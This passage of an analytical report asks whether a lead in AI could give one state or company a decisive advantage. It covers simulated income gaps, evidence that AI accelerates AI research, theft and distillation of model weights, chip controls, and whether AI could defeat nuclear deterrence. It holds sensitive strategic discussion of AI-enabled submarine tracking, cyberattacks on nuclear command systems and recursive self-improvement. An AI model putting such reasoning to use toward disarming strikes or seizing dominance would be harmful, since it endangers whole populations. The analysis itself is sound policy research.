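Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, and gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The table shows the share of runs that ended in each outcome after 20 years, for the shortest and longest head starts.

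| Head start | Investment responds | Follower catches up | Gap widens, but stays under 100-fold | Leader's income 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |

The length of the head start barely affects whether the follower catches up, though it does affect how far the leader pulls away. In the runs where the gap widened but stayed under a hundredfold, the leader ended up only about 30 per cent richer on average.

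Sytsma stresses that these percentages are not forecasts. They depend heavily on the ranges sampled. The technology gap is self-reinforcing in about five eighths of the runs because the range for that rate is −0.30 to 0.50. About 78 per cent of those runs produced a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 involved a self-reinforcing technology gap, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware, and 2 on learning from use alone.

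So the results depend on whether a lead in technology is self-reinforcing, and Sytsma had to assume the answer. For the upper end of the range, the report starts with AI software progress of about 1.4 log units a year and assumes that automated research makes it four times as fast. It then assumes that half of this progress matters for the wider economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed after its ideas have spread, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5. The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated its research. If the follower did so at the same time, the leader would have no extra speed to keep.

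In Sytsma's model, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold income gap, even with an intelligence explosion. When the follower acted once the leader was five times richer, strong measures to restrict the leader's hardware and slow its research prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of the cases with one. The model leaves out alliances and loss of control over AI. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that catching up gets no easier as the gap grows, but notes that if it did get easier, some of the runaway gaps would level off at a very large size.

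### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's scores on an index of many tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but regards that figure as very uncertain and thinks the overall speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

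This was more than many specialists had expected. The blogger thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI improving itself) that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, had argued in July that Anthropic's staff were each more than twice as productive because they were merging eight times as much code as before AI, though others at METR disagreed.

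In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put their own gains much higher, at around twelvefold with the latest internal model. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were right, the company as a whole might be only about twice as fast if half of its research time went to experiments that AI could not shorten.

METR's estimate has weaknesses too. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI may improve faster on these than on real research. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot fully examine the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, part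 of the leader's speed comes from knowledge that rivals could also use.

OpenAI is accelerating as well. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. In November 2026, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, although the usual relationship between compute and loss would predict a slowdown.

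The sevenfold figure is less dramatic than it sounds because the earlier period was almost flat. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI improved its models mainly through later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact. OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The data are therefore better evidence that progress has sped up than that AI is the cause.

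*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can use scarce compute more efficiently than human experts. It gave AI models and 24 experts eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing training data. Each model or expert decided which experiments to run, and the same AI coding agent carried them out on a single chip, with a budget of 40 hours of computing time. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, typically reaching the same score in less than half the computing time. An AI run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

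Until December 2025 this kind of efficiency doubled about every 14 months, but since then it has doubled about every three. On the recent trend, a company three months ahead would get twice as much from each hour of experiments. The quality of the models' final results, however, still doubles only about every 14.6 months. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, as happens in much real research, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half.

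Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions by originality, and it found none with a newly invented component. The human experts invented nothing either, so this doesn't show that AI lacks an ability the experts used. But it leaves open whether AI can keep up the pace once it has to find new ideas instead of combining known ones.

### How soon could the gap widen?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates for advanced AI much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. Every author now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. When Jaffe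 and Sherburn put their own trend into the group's forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* provides some support for caution. Data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally suggest that it handles much shorter tasks in real work than in tests, and that task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the well-known forecasts implied.

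A twofold speed-up could be an early stage of an explosion, or it could level off as experiments and new ideas become the limit. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that conclusion.

Which view is right may depend on compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in ability. Most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had generally estimated. A leader could therefore pull ahead without waiting for new data centres. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers use it to discover those algorithms. If so, the United States, with far more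 chips, would have a much better chance than China of extending a lead of a few months. American companies with similar amounts of compute would find it harder to pull away from one another.

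## Can rivals copy or steal a lead?

A leader benefits from faster research only while its rivals don't have the results. A rival might steal the leader's model or the ideas behind it, train its own model on the answers the leader's model gives, download what others have published, or hire the people who did the work.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of all the chips, data and research that went into training it. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words and parts of words), according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). For $78 million, a thief could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens from a stolen copy. The thief could also run the model without the developer's safeguards, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out.

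The thief would still need chips to run the model, and a great many of them to run thousands of copies at once. It would also need the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, though RAND thinks the thief might work this out from the weights. It wouldn't have the code, training data or experience needed to build the next model.

RAND considers model weights easier to guard than ideas, partly because the weights of frontier models take up terabytes. If a company limits data leaving its servers to one megabyte a second, copying out two terabytes takes about 23 days, which gives its security staff that long to notice.

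A RAND study defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker. Level 1 stops only amateurs. According to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, level 3 is meant to stop organised criminals and disloyal insiders, and level 5 a state that has made the company a priority target. When it announced the study, RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing weakness in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 per cent chance. The study lists 38 methods of attack, and a thief needs only one of them to work.

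RAND also recommended precautions, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, and thought companies could adopt them within a year. More than two years later, in December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Anthropic has described its own security similarly. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company designs its protection against criminals, activists and corporate spies. Anthropic does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that use unknown software flaws, and says no frontier developer can.

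RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for reaching Level 3, which a company could put in place in six to 12 months. Stopping a determined state would take much longer. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argued that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. The work would also hinder research. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, says the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks and restrict what employees can see, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

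Google DeepMind's safety framework, in the version that AI Lab Watch examined, recommends roughly level 4 security only once AI research is largely automated. A company that waited until then to start building that security would be poorly protected during the months when a theft would matter most.

### What intruders have reached

In October 2026 the start-up Cathedral broke into Anthropic's business systems. Its staff tried for a few days and failed, then used AI agents, which got in through flaws in other companies' software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, internal messages and contact details for some customers and partners. Anthropic said they did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

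Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that Cathedral sells cybersecurity, so it gains from a frightening result. Anthropic has an equally clear interest in playing the incident down. But some of the messages concerned Anthropic's most advanced models, so a spy could have learned something useful without getting access to the weights.

In the OpenAI case that month, the company found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September, and the FBI later arrested one of its engineers. OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. The device's data was encrypted, so it is unclear which conversations it captured, if any. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi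 OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that prosecutors did not explain in their complaint why the engineer might have wanted to record them. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese outlet Ifeng.

Other intruders have come closer to the research itself. Infobae reported that in July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got from OpenAI's public developer forum to its internal code repository in less than 72 hours, spending under $3,000 on AI. In early 2023 a hacker took details of OpenAI's designs from a staff discussion forum but did not get into the systems where the company builds its models, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

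Using a model without permission is different from stealing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to access Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it, but could not have taken the model back if they had copied the weights.

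RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the best models of its time leaked permanently, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Both companies had shared those models with outsiders before the leaks. Nobody has reported that an intruder took weights in any of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic described above. But the lack of reports is weak evidence that the weights are safe from states, whose spies have more resources than a start-up and good reason to keep a success quiet.

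### Ideas, papers and people

Research ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, explain that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give one away. To protect ideas from the most capable states, a company might need isolated buildings, intensive staff vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. Each researcher would know only what the job required. These rules would make it harder for colleagues to build on one another's work, which is part of what makes a leading company fast.

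A stolen training method can be more valuable in the long run than stolen weights, because a better method reduces the compute needed to train every later model. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a rival that learned a full year of the leader's improvements could train a model of the same ability with a sixth of the compute it would otherwise need. The rival would still need that remaining compute, as well as engineers who could make the methods work at scale.

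Rivals can freely use ideas from published papers. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. A paper usually leaves out the full code, the data and most of the failed attempts, so a rival has to repeat some of the work. Companies can also stop publishing their best methods. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to encourage this, and warn in *Against racing to AGI* that it would make public scrutiny harder.

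People who change jobs take much of what the papers omit with them. An engineer who moves from one American company to another knows which approaches failed without having to steal anything. But in 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. The files included plans for the data centres where Google trains its models. One of the engineer's documents contained a promise to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform, which would have required many chips as well as the plans.

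The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that OpenAI cannot legally refuse to hire people because of their nationality. Policy researchers have also said that barring foreign talent could significantly slow American progress.

### Distillation and open weights

In distillation, a rival questions the leader's model and collects the answers, along with the written reasoning behind them if it can get it, so it doesn't need to break in. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that the practice has spread from research into mainstream industry with Beijing's encouragement, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and Chinese officials defend it as a standard technique. American companies object mainly to covert, industrial-scale distillation through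 fake accounts.

The table shows traffic to Claude that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes to Chinese developers. The figures cover different periods, so the last column gives a daily average.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
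| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

According to rud.is, Anthropic considers about 10,000 exchanges with Claude enough for a successful attack if they clearly improve the rival's model. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their users' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own, and kept them for training.

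Anthropic competes with these companies, and its figures measure how much they collected, not how much they gained. Moonshot has attributed Kimi K3's improvements to changes in its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* noted in July that the share due to distillation was unknown.

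Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, after American companies made distillation harder. An anonymous source said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If that is right, Zhipu had been relying on American models to keep to its schedule.

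Distillation mainly helps with post-training, in which a developer refines a model for particular tasks. Pretraining gives a model its basic abilities, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the large pretraining runs behind flagship models depend much more on compute. A rival cannot distil a model it cannot use, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which is not open to the public. A leader could therefore prevent distillation by keeping its best models for its own research, but it would give up the revenue from selling them.

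Safeguards on public models can also prevent copying, but rivals may switch to other models. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills after safeguards interfered, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

Open-weight releases give rivals a complete model without theft or fraud, but only when a developer chooses to publish it. Since the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, they do little to help China catch up with the United States. They are more helpful to other countries and smaller companies, which can start from the best open-weight model no matter how far behind they fall.

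This works only while developers keep publishing. A state that expected AI to bring military dominance would have good reason to stop them. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic argued that the most dangerous Chinese model may be one trained in secret for the army and the security services.

### Do chip controls lengthen the lead?

A rival needs chips whether it copies a lead or steals it, and Chinese companies have found ways around American restrictions on the best ones. Transformer reports that Moonshot almost certainly trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said the company had either smuggled the chips into China or used them remotely in Thailand.

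Some of the best evidence that the controls still hurt comes from DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. In comments to investors that leaked in July 2026, Liang said the company needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. DeepSeek would have needed more than a quarter of the about 750,000 chips Huawei could make that year for all its customers. Liang expected the shortage to last at least three years.

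A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended the controls to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times. If each new model is six months behind the American frontier when it comes out, moving from a release every six months to one every year would increase Moonshot's average lag from nine months to 12, and its maximum lag from 12 months to 18. The effect could be larger, because a company with less compute might also release weaker models.

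Companies can adapt. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (individual weights). Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters.

The Cipher Brief's article calls the controls' effectiveness "diminishing" and notes that the American lead shrank while they were in force. That doesn't mean the controls failed, because China might have caught up faster with unlimited chips, and distillation may have made up for some of the shortage. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term, but thinks China could become less vulnerable as its companies learn to use domestic chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 will be critical for showing whether Huawei's systems can handle long training runs.

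The controls therefore probably lengthen the American lead for a few years at most, which would matter most if an intelligence explosion began during those years.

### Does theft rule out a decisive lead?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a decisive lead is unlikely while states can steal models. They imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. A country at level 15 might be unable to dominate one at level 14, and might need to reach level 30 while its rival was still at 15. A gap that large would take time to open, and a rival state could keep closing it if it could steal the leader's model weights whenever it fell too far behind.

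They add the condition that the thief must be skilled enough to use and improve the model, though the thief might be able to get advice on running it from the stolen model. They also acknowledge that AI could strengthen the leader's defences enough to stop the thefts. Their argument is about states, whereas an American company that stole a competitor's weights could face prosecution and would struggle to sell the result.

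Compute may be a bigger obstacle for rivals than skill. According to Transformer, OpenAI planned to run an automated AI research "intern" on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek had in total. Even if DeepSeek stole that system and stopped all its other work, it could run the intern at only about an eighth of OpenAI's planned scale.

A rival that steals the leader's model can still fall far behind if it has much less compute. In the earlier example, the leader's research became ten times faster, and a rival working at the old pace was 30 months behind after three months. Suppose instead that the rival steals the model behind the speed-up at the start, but has only a sixteenth of the leader's compute, roughly the Chinese share today. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, the rival works a quarter as fast as the leader, or at 2.5 times its old pace. In three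 months it makes progress that would have taken 7.5 months at the old pace, while the leader makes 30 months' worth, so the rival ends up 22.5 months behind.

In this example, a single theft removes only a quarter of the gap. If the rival stole the newest model every month, the gap would never exceed 7.5 months, but the rival would have to succeed repeatedly against a leader that might have noticed the first theft. If the rival had as much compute as the leader, one theft would be enough to keep up. The square-root rule is only an illustration, and the rival would do better if research depended less on compute.

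So the argument is strong if progress is gradual and the thief has plenty of chips. It is much weaker in an intelligence explosion, where a stolen model could be out of date within weeks. But a rival may not need to keep up in research to avoid being dominated. A model that finds software flaws could help the rival repair its own networks, which would take far less compute than a research programme.

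### How security changes the incentive to race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to show why this matters. Each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races and its lead is secure, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. The two authors lower the 4 to 3 because rivals might steal or sabotage the lead, or it might never become large enough. A side then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. Only the order of the numbers matters, but better security would move the 3 back towards 4, so racing alone would bring a gain again.

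By the same reasoning, weak security discourages spending on a decisive lead. Suppose a lead costs 40 to gain and is worth 100 to a leader that keeps it, but nothing if a rival steals it. With a 70 per cent chance of theft, the lead is worth 30 on average, which is less than it costs. With a 20 per cent chance, it is worth 80. The effect is smaller for companies that expect to earn their money back from customers before anyone can copy them. Weak security also gives a laggard a reason to spend less on its own frontier research and more on the chips to run what it steals.

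A leader that wants to be careful needs good security. A company six months ahead could use some of that time to test its next model thoroughly, but only if it keeps its lead. If rivals have a 10 per cent chance of stealing the weights each month, the chance that they fail for six months in a row is about 53 per cent. At 2 per cent a month, it is about 89 per cent. A leader that expects to lose its advantage soon has a reason to use it quickly.

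Rivals are likely to see better security as a threat. Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes off distillation and other routes, according to rud.is. If the leader also made theft impossible, a rival would lose a cheap way of keeping up and would have to do more of its own development or try to stop the leader's project. A company might isolate its data centres and vet its staff only to gain time for safety work, but its precautions would look much the same if it were preparing to dominate everyone else. Such protection takes years to build, so a rival might notice the work and act before it was finished.

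## Could a lead in AI overcome a nuclear-armed rival?

A leader whose AI nobody could copy or steal might still be unable to dominate a nuclear-armed rival. Before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat its enemy's army before it could threaten the enemy's cities. A nuclear-armed state can destroy cities even while its army is losing, as long as some of its nuclear weapons survive. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after any attack a secure second strike.

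Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength but little power to make it do things it strongly opposes. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, where size and strength matter most, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak government fighting for its survival may accept more risk than a strong one with less at stake.

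Nuclear weapons give less protection when the stakes are low, because few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over tariffs. But a decisive strategic advantage means the leader can dominate a rival whatever the rival does. To gain one, the leader would have to take away the rival's ability to retaliate, or find a way to dominate it that never provokes a nuclear response.

### What a disarming attack would have to achieve

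An attacker could try to destroy the rival's weapons before launch, cut the links between the rival's leaders and their forces, or shoot down the missiles that survive. It would probably need to do all three. The table is based on a hypothetical rival with 300 warheads and treats each warhead's fate as independent of the others.

| Share the strike destroys | Share of survivors the defence stops | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
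|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 30 | Almost zero |
| 90% | 90% | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.03 | 97% |

Real outcomes would be more extreme, because the warheads on one submarine survive or sink together. A submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one submarine could face far more warheads than the average.

Strategists disagree about how much retaliation is too much. Winter-Levy says most academics think that even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would do so much damage that destroying the other nine tenths would be pointless. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If they are right, AI could make the leading country's threats more believable by making a disarming strike more effective, even if it was still imperfect.

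The attacker would also have to consider other nuclear powers. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues in detail that an AI leader could disarm a rival. Pimpale's earlier essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, set a stricter standard for a decisive strategic advantage, requiring the ability to disable all other states' arsenals at the same time. Even if an American strike disarmed China completely, Russia could still retaliate.

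### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay underwater for months, seawater blocks radar, and only low-pitched sound travels far through a noisy ocean. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another.

To track submarines, AI would have to combine faint signals from many sensors, including sonar, instruments that detect how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and radar satellites that scan the surface for wakes. Pimpale proposes a large constellation of radar satellites that could monitor the oceans in any weather, along with laser satellites that could detect submarines down to 200 metres under clear skies. Satellites would detect each submarine only occasionally, so the attacker would also need underwater drones to follow it. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar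 constellation in 2028.

The rival could jam the sensors, play submarine recordings underwater as decoys, or keep its submarines close to home, where it can protect them. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal, and China in Lake Qinghai. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

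A rival can be slow to adapt, however, and its forces can be more exposed than it expects. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even so, the Navy never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which hide under netting or in tunnels and move at night or under cloud. This search suits AI better. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers in public, which provides pictures for training an AI model. If AI narrowed the search area enough, the attacker could bombard all of it with nuclear warheads without knowing each truck's exact position.

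An attacker might get better at finding a rival's missile trucks with little new hardware, and the rival might not notice the improvement. But the countermeasures are cheap and simple. Even without AI as good as the attacker's, the rival could put nets over roads, build decoy trucks, drive the real ones faster and, in a crisis, attack the satellites.

Missiles in underground silos are easy to find but hard to destroy before they are launched. Several nuclear states are prepared to launch on warning, firing as soon as sensors detect an attack. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could shorten the warning time by firing from submarines near the rival's coast, since a missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. The rival could respond by keeping its forces on higher alert, but that would raise the risk of firing by mistake.

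### Missile defence

A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, a defence has to detect the launch, track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell them apart from decoys and hit them. AI could help track the warheads and identify the decoys, and might design lighter interceptors. But a defence would still need a great deal of hardware. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

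Pimpale thinks AI could make missile defense cheaper than attack. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker can afford to add missiles faster than the defender can add interceptors. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage and could put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

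However, that example needs a hundredfold reduction in cost, while Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A tenfold reduction would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the attacker could still add decoys that cost much less.

Even a tenfold reduction may be too optimistic. At the two rocket companies that Pimpale examines, manufacturing and launches account for 31 to 51 per cent of spending, and research, administration and sales for the rest. If AI did all of the research, administration and sales for free, the products would still cost about a third to a half as much as before. Any further savings would have to come from manufacturing, where Pimpale expects some because research and testing make up most of the price of many parts. For example, a device that satellites use to find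 their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

A rival would see thousands of interceptors going into orbit and have years to respond. It could build missiles that change course in flight, or deliver its warheads without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon adds that a state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's country in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

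### Cyberattacks on command systems

A cyberattack would require building far less. AI would have to find flaws in the networks that warn of an attack and carry the order to retaliate, then exploit them at the right moment. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, though its effects are very uncertain. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over warning systems outright but might confuse or delay them.

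Delay would be useful only if the attacker could destroy the rival's weapons before the rival recovered. The attacker would also need to stay inside the networks unnoticed, because discovery could start a war. It could practise the attack only on a model of the rival's systems, built from what its spies had learned.

The rival could disconnect its systems from outside networks, keep backups that run on different software and print its codes on paper. It could also arrange to retaliate without an order. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that would trigger retaliation if it detected signs that the leadership was gone.

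### Weapons that nobody has invented

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do far more than improve today's weapons. In Situational Awareness, he imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that slip into a rival's territory, find its nuclear weapons and sabotage them. Robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. AI might also discover a way to disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons remotely. The side in the lead would have to build the factories and drones, but he expects robots to multiply quickly once AI can design them.

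His historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. An American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year lead in technology defeated Iraq in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. The war shows what better technology can do to an army, but because Iraq had no nuclear weapons, it provides little evidence about whether better technology can overcome a nuclear deterrent.

A rival cannot prepare a specific defence against a weapon nobody has thought of, but it can spread its forces across submarines, trucks, aircraft and hidden stores, so that no single invention is likely to disable them all. It would also have some time, because even a superintelligence's designs have to be tested and built.

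### Would countermeasures defeat a superintelligence?

Fearon thinks nuclear weapons would still deter a country with a lead in AI. A disarming attack consists of thousands of uncertain steps that all have to work at once, and nobody can test it in advance. A superintelligence could run better simulations, but these would depend on assumptions about forces that the rival is hiding. If it estimated that the attack had a 99 per cent chance of success, a president would have no good way to check. The defender has the easier task, since only a few of its weapons need to survive.

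Fearon also lists things that no AI could do. It cannot break the laws of physics or predict where an attack will come from if a general decides by tossing a coin in private. Some problems may be too complex for any computer. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that combining sensor data well enough for a disarming strike is one of them. Finally, a brilliant weapon design is no use until large organisations agree to build it and learn to operate it.

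Some of these limits are weaker than others. An attacker whose sensors can follow a submarine does not have to predict its random course. The lack of testing is a more serious obstacle because better sensors and cheaper weapons do not remove it.

Some people reply that we cannot infer the limits of a superintelligence from known technology. Fearon calls debates on these terms "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. He argues that if AI could do anything physics allows, racing for it would make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. The only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it. This is a good argument against racing, but it does not show that such weapons are impossible, and being unable to rule them out is not evidence that they will exist.

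A more concrete objection is that rivals may not have time to respond. Fearon's countermeasures take time, and he claims only that they would protect a state whose forces are well prepared. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends mainly on whether the leader gains new abilities faster than its rivals can adapt. Rivals would have years of warning if the leader had to build large constellations of satellites, but they might have none if AI suddenly got better at analysing existing data. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who studies the subject with Winter-Levy, says a very fast intelligence explosion could change their conclusion that deterrence will probably survive.

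Deterrence also depends on what leaders believe. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, in other chapters of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warn that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack first, even if the strike it feared would never have worked. Rendall and colleagues think that unjustified fears could make states quick to fire in a crisis. A frightened state might move its weapons more often or let junior commanders launch missiles, which would make accidents more likely.

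AI could make nuclear war more likely long before it allowed anyone to win one, because worry alone could lead a rival to act, while an attacker would need to be almost certain of success. Even an attacker who was certain might hold back. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not think the public would accept it. Pimpale argues that this restraint could weaken if precise, low-yield weapons reduced the expected deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands.

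Fearon's case is strong if AI improves gradually and the rival has a large, varied arsenal. It is weaker if progress is very fast or the arsenal is small. Even then, a leader could not count on disarming its rival.

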